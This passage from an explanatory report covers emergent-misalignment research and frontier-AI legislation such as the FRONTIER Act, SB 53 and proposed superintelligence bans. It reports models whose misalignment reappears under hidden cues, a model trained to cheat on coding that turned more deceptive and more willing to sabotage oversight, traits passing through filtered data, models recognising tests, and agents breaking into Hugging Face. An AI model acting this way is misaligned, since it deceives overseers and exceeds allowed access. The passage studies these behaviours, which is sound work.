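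Training on a model's own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning, helped in another test. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so. When they later repeated that instruction with unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own false answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that the instructions often failed to produce the intended bad behaviour, perhaps because the models refused. Instructions that fail this way tend to protect less well. A company may therefore be better off using inoculation, but it would still need to check how the instruction affects the model after training.

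### Which character to aim for

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) concentrates on traits it wants to rule out in AI models, and says its research agenda covers spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. Preventing these traits would not settle which good ones a model should have. The focus makes sense for a charity concerned with suffering on an enormous scale, because a spiteful AI might try to cause it. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) say in *A Case for Model Persona Research* that the group studies how such personas generalise, especially when the people overseeing training miss reward hacking or give the model ambiguous signals.

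Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, asks what a good character for an AI would be. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* defines character as how obedient, honest, cooperative or altruistic an AI is, and in what circumstances. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that an AI's character already matters because people ask AI systems for political information, therapy and advice on how to act.

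MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, think competition and customers only loosely constrain how AI systems behave, which leaves room for philosophers' recommendations to have an effect. They also argue that some changes would do a lot of good with little sacrifice, and that early choices may influence later ones. This seems plausible for small matters, such as how a model handles a user's bad plan, but is less clear for traits that would make a product less profitable.

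Anthropic and OpenAI have both written principles for their models' behaviour, which they use in training. Anthropic's constitution for Claude explains values and the reasons for them and leaves much to the model's judgement, although it also contains some absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on an order of authority, in which OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the business using the model, then the user's requests.

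Forethought wants AI models to do more than refuse harmful requests and follow instructions. Its *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) refers to "proactive prosocial drives", meaning tendencies to benefit society as well as the user. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec took nearly the opposite position, prohibiting models from pursuing goals of their own that their instructions did not allow, including enforcing laws or morality.

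This disagreement is partly about whose mistakes are more dangerous. A perfectly obedient AI would help a dictator, while an AI with strong moral drives might resist correction if its developers got the morality wrong, which is the worry behind corrigibility. Forethought's work so far is mostly argument, and it describes the note on advice as exploratory and very tentative. The experiments on emergent misalignment give both sides reason for caution, because models pick up traits from their training examples that are not in any written principles.

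### Good test results and hidden traits

Wang and colleagues found that just 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Dubiński and colleagues later showed that models that seemed no longer misaligned, or never to have become so, could still misbehave when given a cue that resembled the bad training data. One cue, for coding, told the model to write its answer as a piece of Python text.

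| Model and training | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Coding template | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Coding template | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A request that mentions a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |
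| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | Coding template | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The recipe figures are for a single question, and the others are averages over the eight open-ended questions. The last row is fairly encouraging because further training removed most of the problem, even with the cue. But a developer could still run the standard test, get a clean result and miss what was left. The fourth row revises a result from the original experiment, in which the teaching control had looked harmless.

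Outside researchers can run tests like these because they chose the bad data themselves. They usually don't know which examples a company's finished model learned from, so they can't tell which cues to try. They also can't repeat the company's training with one component removed to see what caused a trait, or examine a closed model's features as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Results from open models such as Qwen may not apply to closed ones.

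Access to a model's internals can help detect misalignment that a test misses. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, yet it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, and the "toxic persona" feature became more active. The feature's activity also rose when only 5% of a dataset was bad, even though the test still detected no misalignment. This could be a useful warning sign, but the results of Li and colleagues suggest that a feature found with one kind of bad data might miss misalignment caused by another.

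Checking training data for bad content would not be enough to prevent misalignment. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a GPT-4.1 model, misaligned by training on insecure code, generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned.

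A model that passes a test may therefore have good values, or bad ones that appear only under a cue nobody tried. A more capable model may also have passed because it recognised the test. To find out more, testers would need questions that resemble the model's training data, and only the developers of frontier models have that data.

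## Rules proposed for companies: disclosure, audits and licences

Frontier developers hold most of the evidence about whether their models are dangerous, and before 2026 no American statute required them to publish their safety plans. The mildest proposals would make them publish those plans and report accidents. Stricter proposals would add outside audits, make developers pay for the harm they cause, or require a licence before they train or release a model. Many safety groups support some of these rules, but MIRI considers anything short of a halt inadequate.

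The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) describes three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over the previous 36 months. A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Developers in each tier have all the duties of the tiers below.

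### What experts agreed on in 2023

Many of these rules began as practices that companies could adopt voluntarily. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a GovAI survey, asked experts which practices companies trying to build AGI should follow. Of the 92 people invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 (55.4%) replied. They rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

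The average rating was 1.39, and on average 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice. Support reached 98% for assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities and having third parties audit models. The statement that companies should avoid sudden jumps in capability drew the most disagreement, at 16.2%. Notifying other AI companies was the only practice without majority support.

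Versions of some of these practices later became law. California requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from 2027. Neither state requires the third-party audits that nearly everyone in the survey supported. Schuett and colleagues had described a path in which companies try out practices, the best ones become standards, and legislators turn those standards into law. California roughly followed this path, since several companies had published frontier safety frameworks before the state made them compulsory.

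The survey is weaker evidence for legislation than its percentages suggest. GovAI chose whom to invite, and asked them what companies should do, not what the law should require. It also based some of the statements on what companies were already doing or planning. Respondents from AI companies agreed more strongly (1.54) than academics (1.16). The company respondents may have been unusually keen on safety, but they may also have been endorsing their employers' existing practices.

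### Plans, incident reports and whistleblowers

A law that requires developers to publish a safety framework should ensure that they have a safety plan and don't quietly abandon it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the framework to explain how the company decides which capabilities could be catastrophic, tests for them, and protects the model's weights from theft. The framework would also have to cover the decision to use a model inside the company, which matters if the model helps to build its successor. A company that significantly changed its framework would have 30 days to publish a justification.

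A company can evade such a law most easily by writing a plan that requires very little of it. It can also weaken its plan openly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and gave its reasons, so a duty to publish reasons would not have prevented the change. The FRONTIER Act would go further than California's law by having federal regulators set minimum requirements for these plans.

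Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, criticises existing frameworks for concentrating on prevention. They cover when a single company should tighten its safeguards, but include little about how companies, cloud providers and governments would respond together if a model escaped or an attack spread. He also points out that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower some safeguards if a rival passed the same capability threshold without them. He proposes a public registry where each of these bodies would file its planned response to a set of emergencies. A company might file a plan it never meant to carry out, so he suggests bonds that it would forfeit if it failed to act.

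Incident reports are supposed to stop a developer from hiding a near miss that others could learn from. Companies can evade the duty to report through the definition of an incident. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This is a far lower bar than mass death or permanent loss of control, which "catastrophe" can also mean. A developer must report harm from such a risk, theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and some kinds of deception by the model.

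OpenAI's agents did not cause damage on that scale when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in as a loss of control, but the bill's definitions do not include that phrase. A company could argue that it kept control because it was able to stop the agents afterwards. Regulators could fix this with a clearer definition, but a company also has to notice an incident before it can report it.

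Whistleblower protection helps when managers don't report a danger or don't want to know about it. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 showed why employees might need it. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees risked losing their vested equity unless they promised not to criticise the company. He refused to sign, and OpenAI dropped the condition after the terms became public. A company can still discourage disclosures less openly, through promotions or confidentiality rules. California's protection covers only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company may have to rely on older laws. None of the nine sections in the FRONTIER Act's summary protects whistleblowers.

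### From SB 1047 to its successors

California began requiring companies by law to publish plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers only after a much stricter bill had failed. Senator Scott Wiener introduced that bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, CAIS's advocacy arm, co-sponsored it with Encode Justice and Economic Security Action California. In California, a sponsor is an organisation that helps develop a bill and campaigns for it.

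SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled, and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it selected models by size and cost. He said it would cover large models used for harmless tasks but leave out smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous.

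His objection to the threshold was partly right. Regulators cannot tell from training compute how people will use a model, and a small model trained on viral genomes could be more dangerous than a large chatbot. But a rule based on use would do little about loss of control, which depends on what the model can do. A compute threshold also means small developers don't have to investigate whether the law covers them, because any developer that trained a model with 10^26 operations would know it had done so.

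Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their 2025 report recommended transparency and outside verification. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) sponsored it with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. CAIS's advocacy arm was not a sponsor this time. Anthropic, which had given the amended SB 1047 only lukewarm support, endorsed SB 53.

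New York's RAISE Act also became milder. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

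| Rule | Developers with the main duties | Main duties | Maximum fines | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Shutdown ability, no release at unreasonable risk, yearly audits | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
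| RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Three tiers, all over 10^26 operations | Published framework, yearly audit, licensed verifiers for the largest | $1 million per violation per day | Frameworks due a year after enactment |

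California kept the duty to write a plan and made companies publish it, but dropped the ban on releasing a dangerous model, the shutdown requirement and the yearly audits. It also stopped tying the fine to the cost of training. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. A company might care more about the damage to its reputation from breaking the law than about the fine.

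The shutdown requirement has reappeared in Congress in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill that would make developers maintain ways to suspend their most advanced systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Illinois has followed California and New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, a bill on frontier models, in 2026. The summary of the FRONTIER Act groups SB 315 with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as closely related laws.

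Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a failed Utah bill, HB 286, by the Republican Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required published safety plans and incident reports and given whistleblowers a right to sue. A House committee passed it without dissent, but it died in the Senate after the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". Fiefia plans to bring the bill back.

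Some critics feared that laws like these would harm open models. A developer cannot recall or shut down copies on other people's computers, which is why SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only models the developer controlled. The FRONTIER Act raises another problem because it adds the compute used for the original model to the compute used for later fine-tuning. On one reading, a university group that cheaply adapted a very large open model could become a frontier developer. It would not be a "large frontier developer", so it would mainly have to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but legislators could easily exempt such groups.

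### Who checks the auditors?

A company that writes its own framework can also be wrong, or dishonest, about whether it follows it. Independent audits are meant to catch this. In one of the two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act, every large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check that it complied with its own framework. This could show that the company broke its promises, but a company with a weak framework would pass easily.

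Very large developers would therefore also hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The government would license each verifier after examining its methods and its independence from the AI industry. Verifiers could see unredacted records at any time. If one found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

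Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of verification, argues that competing verifiers could improve their methods faster than legislators could update a statute. Fathom also backed an earlier attempt at the idea, California's SB 813. The 2025 version of that bill would have let private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm from their models. Another California bill, AB 1405, would in its 2025 version have set up a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct.

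The obvious weakness is that the company chooses and pays whoever checks it. A verifier that wants to keep a customer has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. To limit this, the FRONTIER Act would bar the yearly auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, apart from the fee. A verifier would have to disclose its funding, and would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned about the problem and the company had failed to act. These safeguards are sensible, but they still let the company choose its verifier. Having a regulator assign verifiers would prevent that.

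It is also unclear what an auditor should measure. At a debate in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said that legislators should define this first and suggested using international standards bodies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He has a point, since tests of frontier models are still unreliable and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. But audits can already check simpler things, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or secured its model weights.

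The FRONTIER Act's own standard is more troubling. A verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. If it is also expected to bring $50 billion in benefits, the verifier could find the risk acceptable. A company with optimistic sales forecasts could therefore justify a lot of danger, and most of the people exposed to it would have had no say.

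The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes audits of frontier AI, supports the bill but wants clearer auditing provisions. Apollo, whose business includes evaluations, wants outside evaluators to work inside companies, which goes further than the bill. In 2023, FLI asked for compulsory audits. Evaluators have a financial interest in such laws, which would bring them customers.

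### Paying for harm

Liability makes a company pay for damage its model causes. One advantage over detailed rules is that the company, which knows its systems best, would have a reason to look for precautions that no regulator had thought of. In 2023, FLI recommended liability for harm caused by AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants liability rules too, along with compulsory incident reports and government power to halt catastrophically risky models.

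Ordinary liability works badly for the largest risks. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost twice its value or a hundred times as much. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. A company could also argue that the user caused the harm, or that a rival's model would have given the same help.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested charging punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a company's decision causes an accident with $10 million in damage, but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion. The expected cost of the larger disaster was $100 million, so a court might order the company to pay $110 million in total. This would give the company a financial reason to avoid the larger disaster even if it couldn't pay for one. But a court would have to estimate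 the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and experts disagree about such chances by factors of a hundred or more.

The attorney general's power to sue was one of the main disputes over SB 1047. The original bill let the state act before anyone was hurt. Anthropic argued that the state should wait for actual harm or an imminent threat, and legislators largely agreed. This limit protects companies from officials who misjudge a new technology, but it is a poor arrangement if the first serious harm might be too severe to recover from.

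### Permission before training or release

A licence shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to satisfy a regulator before releasing a model, as drug companies do with new medicines. Under liability or disclosure rules, a developer can release a model unless somebody has a reason to stop it. Licensing could stop a company that would otherwise release a dangerous model because a competitor was about to release one. A licence to train would also cover models that are dangerous before anyone outside the company uses them.

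FLI and Encode Justice argued for licences in their joint letter. In 2023 Markus Anderljung of GovAI and colleagues, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards for frontier models. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, recently proposed a version of this. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones a charter from a new authority. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Her proposal is only a framework so far and does not define "AI company", so it might cover a small firm that adapts someone else's model to book dental appointments.

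Developers could avoid a licence by training abroad, splitting a project between companies, or getting more capability from less compute. The FRONTIER Act is vulnerable to the last of these because its regulators could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This protects small developers from later being brought under the law. But if better methods produced dangerous models with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

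The strongest political objection to licences is that they might favour established companies, whose large legal teams can handle an application more easily than a start-up can. When Sam Altman recommended a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, critics accused OpenAI of trying to shut out smaller rivals. The suspicion is reasonable, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 a year later, which suggests that its general support for regulation didn't extend to that particular strict bill. High thresholds also weaken the objection, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford the cost of applying.

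The FRONTIER Act doesn't require a licence, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. The developer could challenge the order at an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent. This seems right, since an order might come too late to stop a model that was already out of control.

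### One federal law or fifty state ones?

Much of the argument about the FRONTIER Act concerns its effect on state laws. Technology companies want Congress to pre-empt these laws, or override them with a national rule. Schruers warned that conflicting rules would be especially expensive for small businesses, some of which might withdraw from states where compliance is difficult. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports his association's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general, while the laws on frontier models cover only a few very large developers.

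Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Fiefia, who had joined 202 other state legislators in opposing the freeze. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its pre-emption of state law would make it do more harm than good.

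The FRONTIER Act replaced that clause with a narrower one. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but would not affect state laws on other subjects, such as protecting minors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* collected praise from Encode, AVERI, Fathom and others. Bullock now called the act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws. AVERI wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. This matters because developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. *What They're Saying* did not quote MIRI, FLI or CAIS, but that doesn't show whether they supported the bill.

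On 19 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a summary of a new version, which would override state laws only if they were less protective than the federal one. Someone would have to decide which law was more protective if, for example, a state required faster incident reports but imposed smaller fines. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

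AI bills could fail without Republican support. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and at least 259 in the House, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". None of the three speakers at the December debate expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

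## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

The FRONTIER Act and most similar proposals would let companies keep building more capable models if they met certain conditions. MIRI, ControlAI and some legislators want governments to ban superintelligence altogether. Nobody has built one yet, and if supporters of a ban are right about the danger, a law that applied only to a finished superintelligence would come too late. Their proposals therefore also restrict precursors, such as large training runs, AI research or particular model abilities.

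### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, where most frontier development happens. Those two countries would be the first members of its governing council. Other powerful states might join later, but the team wanted to keep the council small so that it could change the rules quickly.

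The agreement would set these limits on new training runs:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody could train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need the coalition's approval and would have to accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, they would need neither.

People could go on using existing models. The upper limit on training compute is low by present standards, at a tenth of the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so training it again would be illegal. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

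Enforcement would depend on controlling chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip released in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips through supply records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors at monitored facilities would check whether the chips were running a finished model or training a new one. They would need physical access until someone developed tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips.

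The largest unregistered cluster would need a long time to reach the training limit:

time = training limit ÷ (number of chips × speed × utilisation)

An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in FP8, an eight-bit number format. If training uses half of that speed, 16 chips would perform 10^24 operations in 10^24 ÷ (16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years. With 16-bit numbers, which roughly halve the speed, they would take about four years.

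The same cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so its owner could break the approval rule before anyone noticed. Someone who hid 100 such clusters, with about $50 million worth of chips, would have enough computing power to reach the upper limit in a week, although slow connections between the sites would make it take much longer in practice. The coalition would therefore have to limit the total number of hidden chips as well as the size of each cluster.

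The agreement would also prohibit research that makes general AI models more capable or helps people evade the monitoring. It would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that training runs between the two limits used approved methods, since a new algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

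A country that broke the agreement would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If these failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its work. That wording could cover sabotage or an attack. Yudkowsky wrote more explicitly in a 2023 *TIME* article that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

Countries outside the coalition would face export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, whether or not they were trying to build superintelligence. Members would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Smaller countries would therefore have good reasons to join, but the United States and China could change the rules without them.

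The restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them after alignment researchers have solved problems for years and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project.

### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

A fixed compute limit gets weaker as algorithms improve. If better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given capability by g each year, the amount needed after t years is:

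C(t) = C(0) ÷ g^t

Estimates of g vary widely. Scher and colleagues use 3, from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. In 2025 Ho and others put many benchmarks on a common scale and got about 6. In a post that December, Scher argued that g might be as high as 60 for "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's abilities falls. The table shows how one year of progress at each rate would affect the agreement, using the same chip speed and utilisation as before.

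| Yearly improvement | Compute to match today's 10^24 FLOP model after one year | Time on 16 H100s | Present-day equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP run after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 8 months | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 4 months | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 12 days | 6 × 10^25 FLOP |

If the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell by a factor of 3 each year, developers could match today's 10^24 FLOP model without approval under the agreement in about four years, because they would then need less than 10^22 FLOP. At a factor of 6 it would take about two and a half years, and at a factor of 60 just over one. The highest estimate is rough, and catch-up progress can include gains from training on stronger models' answers as well as from better algorithms, but inspectors would have a problem whatever reduced the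 compute needed.

The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but eventually it would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. They instead propose the ban on research to bring g down and prevent sudden jumps. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of progress at the slowest of the three rates. Another breakthrough might come without warning, or from an approach to AI that needs far less computing power.

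A research ban would probably slow progress a lot, because researchers find and test improvements by running many experiments on large numbers of chips. But the agreement would then depend on inspecting research, which is much harder than inspecting a data centre. A few people could work out a better algorithm on a permitted cluster, and inspectors might learn about it only when someone used it in a monitored run.

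### ControlAI's draft law and the Sobel bill

ControlAI wants individual countries to legislate without waiting for a treaty. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted the bill that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, took to the British Parliament on 8 September 2026. The bill's definition of superintelligence, as quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, is almost word for word the one in ControlAI's draft.

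ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The bill sets no FLOP limit, but it would require the Home Secretary to monitor computing power and large providers to record who used it, how much they used and, if known, what for.

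The draft also lists four "precursor skills", which matter when an AI can exercise them without meaningful human control:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into causing serious harm
- acquiring money or other financial resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed robots

Developers would have to take precautions against materially improving these skills, for example by filtering training data. The rules would also cover other abilities that might lead to these skills. This could restrict much ordinary AI development, since a model that gets better at programming will probably get better at hacking.

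Intentionally automating AI research would be a crime with the same maximum penalty as building superintelligence. The offence would apply when an AI shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A company might avoid liability by having an employee approve each stage with hardly any scrutiny. The definition of automated research does not address "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, although the definition of the precursor skills does.

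Under ControlAI's draft, someone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each further day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe $2 billion and then about $2.7 million a day. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. ControlAI's draft would also require the court to order the destruction of the model's weights and any hardware used, unless they were needed as evidence.

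For the recklessness offence, the court would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence if someone's work had materially improved a precursor skill, though prosecutors would still have to show that the person had handled the risk unreasonably. An employee accused of taking part in someone else's offence would have a defence if they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known they were doing so and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Whistleblowers who acted in good faith would get immunity, and retaliation against them would be a crime.

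The ban would cover work only if a substantial part of it took place in the United Kingdom. It could apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but a developer could move its work abroad. The government would therefore have to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting about it at least twice a year.

Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, meaning one without the government behind it. As Out-Law notes, such bills very rarely become law.

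### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a proposed US ban on superintelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the Senate bill, S. 5493, was formally introduced on 23 September and the House bill, H.R. 10538, on 24 September.

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence that month. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that the summary they first released covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The press release for the introduced bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that has "sufficient capabilities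 to destroy or disempower humanity". An AI that only matched human performance, which many would call AGI, could meet the first definition but would not automatically meet the second.

Besides the permanent ban, the Act would temporarily pause advanced AI development. The Standard reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations count, developers couldn't avoid the threshold by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already released. Taken literally, this would stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety problem.

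The pause would continue until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. A president could presumably prolong it by leaving posts empty. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get final approval before releasing them to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The head of the department would adjust the compute threshold every year. If algorithms improved sixfold in a year, the threshold would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^24 operations to cover equally capable models.

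Under the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The release summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Standard reports that some people could also be banned from the AI industry for ten years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves the company and cancels its charter.

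| | MIRI's agreement | ControlAI's draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence means | AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks | AI that endangers UK security by overcoming or evading its authorities | AI that exceeds people across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Compute rule | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | Monitoring, with no fixed limit | Pause at 10^25 operations or more |
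| Duration | Until development is safe, perhaps decades | No end date | Permanent ban, temporary pause |
| Strongest penalties | Sanctions, then action to disrupt a country's project | Life in prison; £18 million or 10% of turnover | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |
| Status | Proposal only | Introduced by Sobel in September 2026 | Referred to committees in both houses |

The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The present Congress is very unlikely to pass either before it ends in January 2027, when both will expire. Their sponsors could reintroduce them in the new Democratic Congress, but the bills would still need Republican votes. President Trump has called developing superintelligence a race the United States must win.

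### Would a ban catch today's models?

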